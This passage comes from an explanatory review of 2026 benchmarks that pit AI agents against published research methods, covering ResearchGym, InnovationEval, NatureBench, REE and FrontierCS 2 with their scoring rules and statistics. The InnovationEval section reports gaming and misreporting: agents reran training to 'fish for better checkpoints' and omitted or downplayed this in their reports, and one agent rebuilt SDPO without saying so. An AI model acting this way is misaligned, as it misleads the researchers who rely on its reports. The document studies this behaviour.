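The winning method uses the margin by which the model's chosen class scored above the alternatives. It averages the explanation over several noisy copies of the input, smooths it over time and sets negative values to zero. Averaging over noisy copies is an established technique, but Garikaparthi and colleagues consider the method as a whole novel and complementary to the original paper's method. They also note that the agent worked unusually carefully in this run, keeping track of its results, making targeted changes and recovering from errors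 without repeating earlier work.

The same agent rarely managed this. Its other two runs on the task averaged 0.199 on version A, less than half the baseline's score. One good run in 15 might be enough for a laboratory that could easily check every result and discard the other 14.

### Why the other runs failed

Scores stopped rising after about nine hours, and more time didn't help. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agents mostly used them for retries. In *InnovatorBench*, Wu et al. (2026) found that agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best performance on its research tasks, so the plateau may come at different times on different problems. Wu et al. also describe the same impatience and poor resource management that Garikaparthi and colleagues saw.

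To find out whether the agent lacked good ideas or couldn't carry them out, Garikaparthi and colleagues told it the central idea of each missing method. The results were mixed:

- On learning new classes, the agent implemented the idea faithfully and reached an accuracy of 78.52, slightly less than its best run without the hint.
- On generating practice data, it understood the idea, but its generator never produced any data. The final return was 71, compared with 1,407 in its best run without the hint.
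- On the materials task, its score rose from 49% of the authors' to 83%.

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution was a bigger obstacle than ideas, and the first two results support this. The third suggests that a good idea can matter a great deal when it is easy to program. That comparison is also somewhat biased against the hint, because it uses one run with the hint and the best of three without it.

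The agents' own ideas were also very similar. In more than 20 runs on learning new classes, every method combined small trainable add-ons to the model with a penalty for changing important parameters. The agents gave these methods different names, but the methods differed only slightly. On the materials task, the human researchers had scraped thousands of documents to build a new dataset, while the agents always wrote rules for recognising chemical terms. Running many agents in parallel adds little if they all try the same approach.

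Newer models in commercial harnesses had similar problems, even with twice the budget. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex didn't match the authors on any task. Their best result was 98.5% of the authors' score on learning new classes, just below the baseline's 98.8% when calculated from both of the task's measures.

On the image task, Claude Code reported recall of 79.0% from images to captions and 79.26% from captions to images. The two figures came from different configurations, each of which scored only 0.1% in the other direction. Garikaparthi and colleagues discarded the results after checking them and finding this.

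### InnovationEval: match a paper that the model has never seen

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried a larger budget and a single target, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). This training technique comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results from Epoch AI's benchmark InnovationEval.

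SDPO is an alternative to GRPO, a common method for training language models on their own attempts at problems. Under GRPO, the model attempts a programming problem several times, and each attempt gets a single score relative to the others. The score can indicate that an attempt failed, but not which part was wrong. SDPO also gives the model the error messages and failed tests, and the model uses them to reassess each word of its attempt. Training then pushes the model to make the better choices even without the feedback. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many attempts.

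The agents had to develop a new technique that improved on a strong existing baseline by as much as SDPO had, but they didn't have to rediscover SDPO itself. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results without human help. The two main agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose training data didn't include the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the TasteVal budget, and no internet access.

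Neither agent came close. Only Sol improved on the baseline, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training considerably, and part of the improvement came from repeated runs rather than the method. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. If SDPO's gain is the 7.6 percentage points between GRPO and SDPO on LiveCodeBench, 15% would be about 1.1 points.

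### Reruns and oversold reports

When they stopped making progress, both agents repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. The gain from luck can be large. In one comparison from *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), a later study of SDPO and GRPO, GRPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across four random seeds. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of eight repeats will on average be 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.4 points. An agent that changed nothing and reported the best of eight would seem to have achieved 45% of SDPO's 7.6-point gain, three times what Sol achieved.

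Both agents' transcripts show that they knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only briefly in its final report, and only for some of the measures. Sol left them out of its final report.

The two reports also exaggerated how new and useful the methods were. They described the methods in detail, although these had contributed little to the scores, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the agents had based them on. Owen and Bye say that the reports weren't directly untrue but left out facts that a reader would need. They can't tell whether the agents were cheating deliberately, confused or simply incoherent. In any of these cases, a person has to check everything before relying on it.

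### Agents that already knew the answer

While Owen and Bye were finishing their study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its report never mentioned the technique, but it had searched the starting code for SDPO by name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of the three models matched the paper's score.

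These results agree with ResearchGym's hint test, where knowing the idea wasn't enough either. They are also consistent with Fable 5.1's strong result on TasteVal, where it could do well by combining known techniques and didn't have to write the code.

### How much one target paper can show

With only one target, researchers can examine every run in detail. Owen and Bye found the repeated runs and borrowed methods by reading transcripts, which would be hard to do for hundreds of tasks. Their result also disproves the claim that these agents can reliably match a published innovation if they have enough computing power. But researchers can't estimate a win rate from one paper, because the agents might have matched many others or none.

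SDPO's lead over GRPO also varies with the setting, so the same gain can close a different share of the gap. In one set of results in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, SDPO led GRPO by 3.8 points with one model and by 13.2 with another. A gain of 1.1 points would close 29% of the first gap and 8% of the second.

Other groups found even smaller advantages. In a coding experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026), GRPO's accuracy was 0.639, SDPO's was 0.643, and a newer method, DistIL, reached 0.660. DistIL therefore closed 525% of the 0.004 gap between GRPO and SDPO. On the experiment's second score, where SDPO led by more, DistIL closed 127% of the gap. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to writing fast programs for graphics processors and found that it did slightly worse with feedback from failed attempts (26.3%) than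 without it (30.4%), though results varied a lot between repeats. An agent could therefore have looked much better or worse if Epoch AI had chosen a different model or test for the same paper.

Comparing agents with a successful paper also favours the human side. Many researchers have tried to improve on GRPO, and those who failed mostly didn't publish. InnovationEval didn't give a group of experts the same 3,000 hours, so nobody knows what fraction of them would have found something as good as SDPO. If it were one in twenty, a single failure by each of two agents would hardly distinguish them from good researchers.

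Finally, a target paper can be used only until models have learned about it. InnovationEval reached that point before Epoch AI had published the results. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the test, and each time it will need papers newer than the training data of the models it tests.

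## Scientific programs: 18% of tasks in one test, 86% in another

InnovationEval had a single target paper, but two other benchmarks from 2026 each have about a hundred targets from many fields of science. In *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng, Zuo and colleagues, June 2026), the best of twelve agents won on 17.8% of 90 tasks. In *REE* (Xuan, November 2026), the best of four agents won on 86 of 100. The models, tasks and rules all differed, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much AI improved in those five months.

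### From 5,500 papers to 90 tasks

Wang and colleagues started with about 5,500 papers from ten journals in the Nature family, such as *Nature Methods*, published between 2022 and 2025. They kept the papers that met three conditions:

- The main contribution is a machine-learning method for a scientific problem, not a laboratory experiment or a theory.
- The authors claim the best result so far on some measure of quality, and a program can compute that measure without human judgment.
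- The data are public and take up no more than 50 gigabytes.

About 200 papers passed. A language-model agent then tried to turn each one into a task, and about 160 made it through this stage. The agent kept every file needed regardless of method and left out everything specific to the paper's method. People confirmed the most important corrections. Each finished task has a description, the data and an evaluator with hidden answers, but no starting program. The files don't identify the paper, and the agents being tested can't search the web.

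To find faulty tasks, the researchers gave two models the source papers and told them to reproduce the methods. They dropped 45 tasks as a result and made small repairs to 17 others. On the 90 that remained, Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published result or beat it on 30 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 21, and at least one of the two did so on 35. For the other 55, these runs didn't confirm that the paper's method can reach its published score within the benchmark's limits, which are four hours and, on most tasks, one consumer graphics processor. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to those limits and to the models' ability, not to faults in the tasks.

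### The gap g and the 10% threshold

The 90 tasks use 81 different main measures, so the researchers convert each result to a relative gap:

g = d × (agent's score − published score) / |published score|,

which is AlphaResearch's excel@best with the absolute value in the right place. As before, d is +1 when higher scores are better and −1 otherwise. Most tasks have several datasets, and the task's g is the average over them. A dataset with no valid answer counts as −1.

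The agent matches the paper if g is at least 0, but it wins only if g is greater than 0.1, which means its score is more than 10% better than the published one. The 0.1 threshold rules out most differences that could be noise. On the 16 tasks that both models reproduced, 90% of the deviations from the published score were no larger than 0.031. The true spread is probably wider, because runs that ended more than 5% below the published score didn't count as reproductions.

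A strict threshold also makes up for a weakness in the grading. During a run, the agent can submit as often as it likes and see its exact score each time on the test data that determine its grade, so it can tune its program to those cases. Grading on held-out tests would prevent this.

However, a 10% improvement is much harder to achieve on some measures than on others. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 95% and an agent reaches 96%. Then g = 0.01/0.95 ≈ 0.01, far below the threshold. If the paper had reported the same result as an error rate of 5%, the agent's 4% would give g = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, well above it. If a measure can't exceed 1 and the published score is above 0.91, even a perfect answer has a g below 0.1.

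Error rates can also produce extremely negative values of g. An agent with an error of 0.1 on a task where the published error is 0.001 gets g = −99, which alone lowers its average over 90 tasks by 1.1. Claude Opus 4.7, the best agent, had a mean g of −4.54 but a median of −0.007. Wang and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the shares of tasks on which agents beat or match the published result.

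### Results by field

Opus 4.7 at least matched the paper on 43 tasks (47.8%), including 16 wins. GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash won on 14 tasks each, GPT-5.5 won on 13, and the weakest agent, which used MiniMax-M2.7, won on one. The table shows Opus 4.7's results as task counts, recalculated from the printed percentages.

| Field | Tasks | Wins | Matches, including wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular omics (large-scale molecular measurements of cells) | 31 | 7 | 17 |
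| Protein biology | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| Biomedical modelling | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Physical modelling | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| Molecular design | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Relational reasoning | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 90 | 16 | 43 |

Biomedical modelling was hard for every agent. Only Opus 4.7 won any molecular design tasks. In relational reasoning, ten of the twelve agents matched the paper on three of the five tasks, but none won any. This would happen if scores were already close to the maximum, leaving no room for a 10% improvement.

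Fifteen of the tasks draw on more than one field. The ten agents that the researchers analysed in more detail matched the paper in 28.0% of their runs on these tasks and 33.1% on the rest. With so few tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked all the runs for forbidden shortcuts, such as made-up outputs. It disqualified 13 submissions from GPT-5.5 but none from Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Because the judge comes from the same company as the Opus models, a check by another company's model would make this comparison more convincing.

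### Ordinary prediction in place of scientific methods

Wang and colleagues classified the methods used in 900 runs, one by each of the ten agents on each task. The agents often turned the scientific problem into supervised prediction, in which a model learns from examples with known answers to predict the answers for new cases. A biologist might build a method around how genes regulate one another, while an agent might feed the same measurements into a general-purpose predictor.

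The agent matched or beat the paper in 32.2% of the runs. General engineering accounts for 82.7% of these successes, including supervised prediction (45.5% of successes), tuning, data-processing pipelines, and larger or pretrained models. The agent reasoned its way to a different method that suited the science in only 8.3% of the successes. In the other 9.0%, its method was close to the paper's.

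This habit may have hurt the agents less than it seems. They used supervised prediction in 41.4% of all runs. If the 45.5% figure for successful runs counts the same kind of run, about 35% of the runs with supervised prediction matched the paper, compared with 30% of the others.

The researchers attributed 45.1% of the runs that fell short to a wrong choice of method, 24.4% to too little time or computing power, and only 3.1% to misunderstanding the task. They conclude that the main obstacles are choosing a method and developing it far enough, rather than writing working code.

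Two of their other results suggest that a better choice of method would help only somewhat. Agents that used a method from the same broad family as the paper's matched the paper's result in 37.7% of runs, compared with 29.6% for agents that used a different family, so most runs with the right kind of method still fell short. Opus 4.6 also did no better when it had the paper. With the paper, it came within 5% of the published score or beat it on 30 tasks, while without the paper it fully matched the score on 33. Being told to follow the paper may have kept it from using an easier method that would have worked. ResearchGym's hints had similarly mixed effects.

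Web search was turned off, but the models may have been trained on some of the papers, which date from 2022 to 2025. This doesn't seem to have helped much, since the success rates above imply that the agents used the same family of methods as the paper in only about a third of runs.

### REE: improving a working program

The Research Entrance Exam (REE) has 100 problems from 23 domains in five broad areas of science. The problems come from active research, and specialists in the relevant field reviewed each one. For each problem, the agent gets a working program and up to 12 hours to improve it. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100* (2026), agents can use development data as they work, but held-out tests determine the final score. An agent wins if it scores higher than an established human expert solution to the same problem.

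| Model | Wins out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67 |
| Grok 4.7 | 61 |

Opus 5.5 won by more than five points on 72 of the problems and by five points or less on another 14. Each model attempted each problem only once, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference from NatureBench.

The two leading agents passed the expert solution within two hours on average. Xuan reports that their best solutions mostly adapted or combined the field's established methods. The experts and models on TasteVal also mostly worked with known components. But on NatureBench, the agents tended to use general methods from outside the field.

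### What could explain the difference

The two benchmarks differ in almost every part of their design.

| | NatureBench | REE |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Source of the tasks | Papers claiming the best result so far | Active research in 23 domains |
| Starting point | Data and a description | A working program |
| Time limit | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| Human reference | The score printed in the paper | An expert solution tested under comparable conditions |
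| Rule for a win | More than 10% better | Any higher score |
| Best win rate | 17.8% | 86% |

**The win threshold** is the only difference whose effect can be measured directly from the published results. If any improvement counted as a win on NatureBench, Opus 4.7's win rate would rise from 17.8% to at most 47.8%, or slightly less if some of its scores exactly equalled the paper's. The threshold therefore accounts for up to 30 points of the 68-point gap. NatureBench's threshold can't be applied to REE's results, because five points on REE's common scale needn't correspond to a 5% improvement in the underlying measure.

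*Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, with two other versions in between. Progress over those months was fast. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of 70 workflows from scientists' own research, Opus 4.8 solved 10.5% and Opus 5, released eight weeks later, solved 30.0%. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5's compute multiplier was almost three times that of Opus 4.8.

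But newer models probably don't explain the whole difference. GLM-5.2 at least matched the paper on 41.1% of NatureBench tasks, and its successor, GLM-5.3, beat the expert on 67% of REE problems. GLM-5.3 is much weaker than the newest Claude models. It solved 8.1% of the workflows on Terminal-Bench-Science, slightly fewer than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released only six weeks after Opus 4.7, the best model on NatureBench. If that ranking carries over, a model not much stronger than Opus 4.7 can beat the expert on two-thirds of REE problems, so much of the difference must come from the tests.

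**The starting program.** Most agents on NatureBench submitted a solution that the evaluator could score on nearly every task. A starting program may therefore help more by showing the agent a suitable approach than by giving it code that runs. This would prevent some of the failures that Wang and colleagues attribute to a wrong choice of method. Having a starting program might also explain why the agents on REE stayed closer to the established methods of each field.

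*Automating ML for Science* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Its agents started from strong published baselines on 20 scientific benchmarks and tried to improve them. Opus 4.6 raised the scores by 10.4% on average and GPT-5.4 by 4.4%. On NatureBench, where the same two models started without a program, Opus 4.6's median result was 6% below the published score and GPT-5.4's was 12% below.

The comparison favours the starting program, though, because an agent that already has the baseline can match it by changing nothing. Many of the gains would also be too small to count on NatureBench. On the ATAT benchmark, for example, the best of four agents raised the score from 82.79 to 84.07, but a 10% improvement would have required 91.07.

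NatureBench's human reference is the score published in a paper, which may come from days of training on many processors. The agent has four hours and usually one processor, so some published scores may be unreachable within these limits, even with the paper's own method. REE avoids this problem by testing the expert solution under conditions comparable to the agent's.

The experts' solutions may also be weaker on REE. Every NatureBench paper had to claim the best result so far, but an established solution on REE could be a field's standard method that newer work has already beaten. Opus 5.5 does less well against references closer to current research. In FrontierCS 2, it has to beat code that researchers released with their papers, and it won on 28 of 48 tasks (58%) (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*).

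REE's 12-hour time limit probably matters less than it seems to for the leading agents, which needed only two hours on average to pass the expert. But some of those wins may have taken much longer than the average, and weaker agents may have needed the extra time.

The two tests also chose their problems differently. Wang and colleagues selected papers that a pipeline could turn into fair tests, then removed the tasks that proved faulty. Specialists reviewed every problem on REE. Neither process was meant to produce a representative sample of scientific research, and both leave out work that needs physical experiments or human judgment of the results. One set of problems may be easier to improve on than the other, and this difference is the hardest to measure.

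### Runs that would separate the causes

The most useful next step would be to run the same model on both benchmarks. Running Opus 5.5 on NatureBench would take at most 360 hours on one processor, about an eighth of the processor time each main agent had on InnovationEval. But NatureBench's tasks have been public since June, so a newer model may have learned about them in training, as happened with InnovationEval's target paper.

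Running Opus 4.7 on REE would avoid this problem, because the model is seven months older than the benchmark. If it won on about 70 problems, differences between the tests would explain most of the gap that remains after adjusting for the threshold. If it won on about 50, newer models would explain most of that gap.

Researchers can test the effect of the starting program only by running the same tasks with and without one. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* does this for optimisation problems, with the same rules for both versions. NatureBench would be easy to adapt because its creators already ran a simple baseline program on each task to check the evaluator. They could give that program to half of the agents.

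Researchers could test whether the human reference is fair by running each paper's original code for four hours on the agents' hardware and using that score instead of the published one. If agents then won far more often, many of their losses on NatureBench would be due to the original researchers' larger computing budgets rather than better methods.

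## The authors' own code as the bar: FrontierCS 2

FrontierCS 2, released in October 2026, uses the researchers' own code as the human reference instead of a published score. Mang and colleagues take a paper's released program and delete the part that implements the paper's contribution, and the agent has to write a better replacement. The deleted code and the agent's replacement run on the same tests.

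The benchmark has 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science. Databases and machine learning have nine tasks each, and the other areas include cryptography, networks, robotics and bioinformatics. The researchers built 47 of the tasks from 44 papers, and the remaining one is an original code-breaking challenge.

*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the benchmark, in which models received 156 problem statements and wrote one program for each, which they could not run. On the contest-style problems, the best model scored 29 out of 100 and human experts scored 95, but the researchers had accepted each of these problems only if the expert solution was well ahead of the best model's.

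Deleting code from a working project is an older idea. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) describes a benchmark that removes functions from papers' code and asks agents to reproduce the published results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, succeeded 36.5% of the time with one function missing and 9.6% with two missing. ResearchGym also removes a paper's method, but it compares agents' results with published scores instead of with the removed code.

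### Rebuilding a method for faster video

One task comes from *SVG-EAR* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for generating videos faster. A video model divides a clip into tokens, each covering a small part of the picture for a short time. In a step called attention, the model computes how much each token should use information from every other token. A clip in the paper's tests has 75,600 tokens, or about 5.7 billion pairs, and the model repeats this step many times.

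SVG-EAR saves time by computing only some of the pairs exactly:

1. It groups similar tokens into clusters, so that the pairs fall into blocks. Each block contains all the pairs between two clusters.
2. It predicts how large the error would be if it estimated a block from cluster averages.
3. It computes the blocks with the largest predicted error per pair exactly, until it has used up a fixed budget.
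4. It estimates the remaining blocks from the averages.

The strength of a pair depends on exp(q · k / √d), where q and k are lists of d numbers that represent the two tokens. The estimate replaces k with k̄, the average of its cluster. To predict the error cheaply, the method also replaces q with its cluster's average q̄ and calculates

(exp(q̄ · k̄ / √d) − exp(q̄ · k / √d))².

In one of the paper's tests, the method computed about 26% of the pairs exactly and generated videos 1.59 times as fast as full attention, which computes them all.

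To make the task, Mang and colleagues deleted the class that carries out this method, along with three of its functions. These functions average each cluster, choose the blocks to compute, and compute those blocks while estimating the rest. The code that the agent receives still declares and calls them, so the agent can see what input each one takes and where the result goes. The agent may edit only the files that contained the deleted parts.

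The replacement has to meet four thresholds, which the researchers set from the reference's own measurements.

| Measure | What it captures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time to generate a clip | At most 0.96 times the reference's |
| PSNR | Pixel-by-pixel similarity | Within 0.25 decibels of the reference's |
| SSIM | Similarity of local structure | Within 0.01 of the reference's |
| LPIPS | Difference in features that a neural network detects | Within 0.005 of the reference's |

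The three image measures compare each clip with the one the same model generates with full attention. A drop of 0.25 decibels in PSNR means that the mean squared error of the pixels rises by about 6%.

The latency threshold also makes memorisation less of a concern. The authors' code is public, so a model may have seen it in training, but an exact copy would be too slow to win.

Simply computing fewer blocks exactly is unlikely to work either. Zhou and colleagues tested a faster setting of their method that ran 1.75 times as fast as full attention. It took about 0.91 times as long as the normal setting, which would comfortably meet the latency threshold. But its average PSNR was 1.06 decibels lower, more than four times the permitted drop, and it would also miss the other two image thresholds. An agent probably needs a better way to choose or estimate blocks.

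### What the agent can see

The agent and the evaluator, which Mang and colleagues call the judge, run in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments). A program called the driver forwards the agent's submissions to the judge and its requests to the language model. The agent has no other network access, so it can't download the authors' code.

During its five hours, the agent can submit patches (sets of changes to the permitted files), and the judge runs each one on a development suite based on the paper's tests. The agent gets back a score and the number of development tests that meet each threshold. It doesn't see the reference's score or the evaluator's code.

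Agents get 100 scored submissions on 25 of the tasks but only three on seven others, where each test is slow or compute-intensive. For SVG-EAR, the agent can submit 25 times and use 15 hours on an H100 processor for its own experiments. Scoring that one run can take far more computing, up to 364 processor-hours.

FrontierCS 2 scores only the submission that the agent names as final, and an agent that names none gets zero. Mang and colleagues leave the choice to the agent because choosing is part of a researcher's work. MLRC-Bench instead uses the version with the best development score.

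A run wins, or "passes" in the paper's terms, only if the final submission meets the threshold for every metric on every held-out test.

### 28 wins, and 16 tasks that nobody won

Mang and colleagues ran 12 agents once on each task, for 576 runs in total. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, won the most tasks, 28 (58%), and every other agent won fewer than half. On 16 of the tasks, no agent won.

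These figures imply that the agents mostly won on the same tasks. At least one agent won on 32 tasks, and Opus 5.5 won on 28 of those, so the other 11 agents added only four. Running all 12 agents and keeping the best result on each task would raise the win rate from Opus 5.5's 58% to 67%.

The win rates are also imprecise because there was only one run per task. If the tasks were independent trials, the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 would be about 44% to 72%.

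By December 2026 the leaderboard covered 20 models, and Opus 5.5 was no longer the only one above half. Faisal reports 26 wins each for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, 24 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 22 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top models cost roughly $17 to $40 per run.

Gemini 4 Argon was also one of the original 12 agents, so it had at most 23 wins in October. Its provider had refused to complete two of those runs, which counted as losses. Winning both would have brought Argon to at most 25, so at least one of its additional wins must have another cause, such as a luckier run or a change to the harness. A lead of two or three wins on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

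The results don't establish Faisal's conclusion that agents already work at the level of researchers on this kind of task. As on InnovationEval, no researchers attempted the tasks under the same conditions.

Some references may also be easier to beat than others. One comes from a 2008 paper on generating software tests and another from a 2017 paper on comparing DNA sequences. Researchers have had years to publish better methods for such problems, and an agent could win by using one it learned in training. Research code can also leave room for ordinary engineering improvements, since its authors may have written it mainly to demonstrate an idea.

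### A higher combined score can still be a loss

The judge also gives each final submission a combined score from 0 to 100. Most of the runs that beat the reference on this score still lost, because they missed a threshold on at least one metric or test.

The reason is that a combined score lets a large gain in one place make up for a loss in another. In the task Progent, the agent has to protect AI assistants from attacks without making them less useful. The score is the assistants' usefulness under attack multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. Suppose that the reference's assistants are 80% useful and withstand 95% of attacks, while the agent's are 90% useful and withstand 90%. The scores are then

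0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 for the reference and 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 for the agent.

The agent scores higher than the reference, but twice as many attacks succeed against its assistants. The agent would lose if the judge required it to match the reference on security.

Good results on most tests can also hide bad results on a few. Faisal describes a task on which Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score of any agent but lost because it fell short on two of 24 test articles. The task is apparently KV Compaction, in which the agent has to shrink the data a language model stores about an article it has read, while keeping the model able to answer questions about the article.

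Conversely, some winning runs have a combined score no higher than the reference's. Some tasks have thresholds that allow small losses, as SVG-EAR's do for image quality, so a run could be slightly worse on some metrics and still win.

The strict rule is practical because someone who replaces a component of a working system usually wants the new one to be at least as good in every respect that matters. But the rule reduces each run to a win or a loss, so Mang and colleagues examined three tasks closely to find out what this leaves out.

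### Private lookups

Private information retrieval lets someone read an entry in a database without the server learning which one. *Efficient Pre-processing PIR Without Public-Key Cryptography* (Ghoshal, Zhou and Shi, 2024) presents QuarterPIR, a scheme in which the data sent per lookup grows with the fourth root of the database's size. A database 16 times as large needs about twice as much data per lookup.

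The client, the program doing the lookups, first builds a compact summary of the database. Each later lookup takes one short request and one short reply. The agent must rewrite how the server answers, and it may also change the messages and the client. To win, its code has to return the right entry every time and beat the reference on data sent per lookup, every timing, and the memory the client needs.

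In the authors' code, the server's reply contains the answer and one extra value for each group of entries in the database. The client needs only one of these values, to correct part of its summary after the previous lookup. It can't ask for that value alone, because the request would reveal the location of the previous lookup.

The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced all the extra values with two checksums. It relied on the fact that the client already has its own copy of the values and knows the only two groups where that copy can differ from the server's. An example with ordinary numbers shows why two checksums are enough. Suppose that the server's values for four groups are 5, 2, 7 and 4. The client has 5, 3, 7 and 1, and knows that only the second and fourth can be wrong. The server sends the sum of its values, 18, and a second sum in which it multiplies each value by its position:

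1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 7 + 4 × 4 = 46.

If x and y are the correct second and fourth values, the client can write

5 + x + 7 + y = 18 and 5 + 2x + 21 + 4y = 46,

which gives x = 2 and y = 4. The same two checksums would be enough for thousands of groups. The construction comes from RAID-6, a way of storing data so that it survives the failure of two disks.

According to Faisal, the checksums reduced the data per lookup by 27% without weakening privacy. Most agents won on this task, but no other winning run came close to that reduction. A win counts the same whether an agent saves a few bytes or hundreds. The combined score didn't reflect which idea was best either, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher than Muse Wonder despite saving much less data. Mang and colleagues discovered the checksums only by reading the submitted code.

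### A packet scheduler

A network switch must decide which waiting packet to send next. *BBQ* (Atre, Sadok and Sherry, 2024) presents a circuit that keeps packets in order of priority and finds the most urgent one quickly. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure.

The circuit uses a tree of bits to track which priorities have packets waiting. A bit is 1 if at least one packet is waiting below it, so the circuit can follow the first 1 at each level down to the most urgent packet. Each bit also has a counter of the packets below it, so the circuit can reset the bit to 0 when the last one leaves.

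The agent has to rewrite the logic for the tree's levels. It wins if its circuit is correct and beats the authors' on throughput and worst-case delay at every tree size, including a larger one it never sees during development.

A circuit's slowest step limits its clock speed. On the smaller trees, the slowest step in the authors' design begins by reading a counter from memory. The previous operation may have changed the same counter, so the circuit must check the value against recent updates before using it.

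Only Gemini 4 Argon, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the authors' circuit. Gemini 4 Argon kept the counters in memory but made the circuit do most of the checking before the value arrived. Opus 5.5 moved the counters into registers, which the circuit can access immediately, and made it update a whole level of the tree in one clock cycle. Other agents also used registers, but their circuits were still slower than the authors' on the largest tree.

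Opus 5.5 had the fastest circuit and the highest combined score. On the biggest tree, its circuit was the largest of those that won, while Argon's was about the same size as the authors'. Circuit size doesn't count toward a win or the combined score.

This omission matters because scalability was one of the main goals of the original research. Atre and colleagues built a version with 32,000 priorities, about eight times as many as the largest tree in the task. Opus 5.5's design scored highest on the benchmark but doesn't work for the large trees BBQ was designed for, so an engineer who needed one would have to use the original code instead.

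Mang and colleagues think that benchmarks of this kind will need to report such side costs next to the wins.

### Video attention

No agent beat the authors' code on SVG-EAR. GPT-6 Astra came closest with a program that kept the same overall design but measured errors instead of predicting them. Every few steps of video generation, the program computed exact attention for a small sample of tokens and compared the result with what several smaller budgets would have produced. Each part of the model then used the smallest budget that kept the error below a limit.

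Astra also corrected a bias in the estimates from cluster averages. The bias probably arises because the exponential of an average is lower than the average of the exponentials. For example, if two tokens have exponents of 0 and 2, the true average is (1 + 7.39) / 2 ≈ 4.19, but the estimate from their average exponent is exp(1) ≈ 2.72, about 35% too low.

Astra's version was faster than the authors' on every held-out clip, and its videos were closer on average to those made with full attention. It lost because it missed the image-quality thresholds on two clips. Most of the other agents also beat the authors' time on every clip, but none met all the image-quality thresholds.

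The win rate counts Astra's run the same as one that produced no working code. Astra's version would probably improve on the published method for someone who generates many videos and cares about average quality, but someone who needs every clip to be at least about as good as before would have reason to keep the authors' code.

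## Turning many results into one comparison

A benchmark with several problems needs a way to summarise its results, and the choice of summary can change the conclusion. AlphaResearchComp has eight problems, few enough to try several summaries by hand. The agent's margins, calculated from the scores that Yu and colleagues reported, were −6.04%, −0.23%, −0.13%, −0.01%, 0, 0, +0.08% and +0.10%.

| Summary | Result |
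|---|---|
| Win rate | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Win rate if a tie counts as half a win | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| Share of problems won or tied | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Win rate if the two circle problems count as one | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Mean margin | −0.78% |
| Mean margin without the third autocorrelation inequality | −0.03% |
| Median margin | −0.01% |

The win rate doesn't reflect the size of the margins, so a loss of 0.01% counts as much as a loss of 6%. The mean, which excel@best was meant to report, does reflect size, but here one problem accounts for almost all of it. The median shows that the agent and the human researchers performed almost equally well on a typical problem.

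The mean is also sensitive to mistakes in the references. If AlphaResearch's evaluator used the absolute value on the third autocorrelation inequality, the loss there was about 3% and the mean margin is −0.4%. Correcting the reference for MSTD instead moves the mean to −1.2%. The median stays within 0.1% of zero in both cases.

Percentage margins from different problems aren't directly comparable. The distance-ratio scores are squares of the ratio, which roughly doubles small margins. The agent's 0.23% loss would be 0.12% if measured on the ratio itself.

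The right summary depends on how the results will be used. A researcher who can keep the human solution wherever the agent does worse loses only the cost of a bad run. Negative margins should then count as zero, which gives a mean gain of 0.02%.

### How much eight problems can show

A win rate of 25% on eight problems is weak evidence of the win rate on other problems of the same kind. An interval shows this uncertainty as the range of underlying win rates that fit the result, assuming the eight problems are a random draw from a larger collection.

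For two wins in eight problems, the "exact" 95% interval for the agent's true win rate runs from 3% to 65%. If the true rate were 65%, the agent would win two or fewer of the eight problems 2.5% of the time, and if it were 3%, the agent would win two or more about as often.

The more familiar textbook formula works badly here. For a win rate p on n problems, it gives

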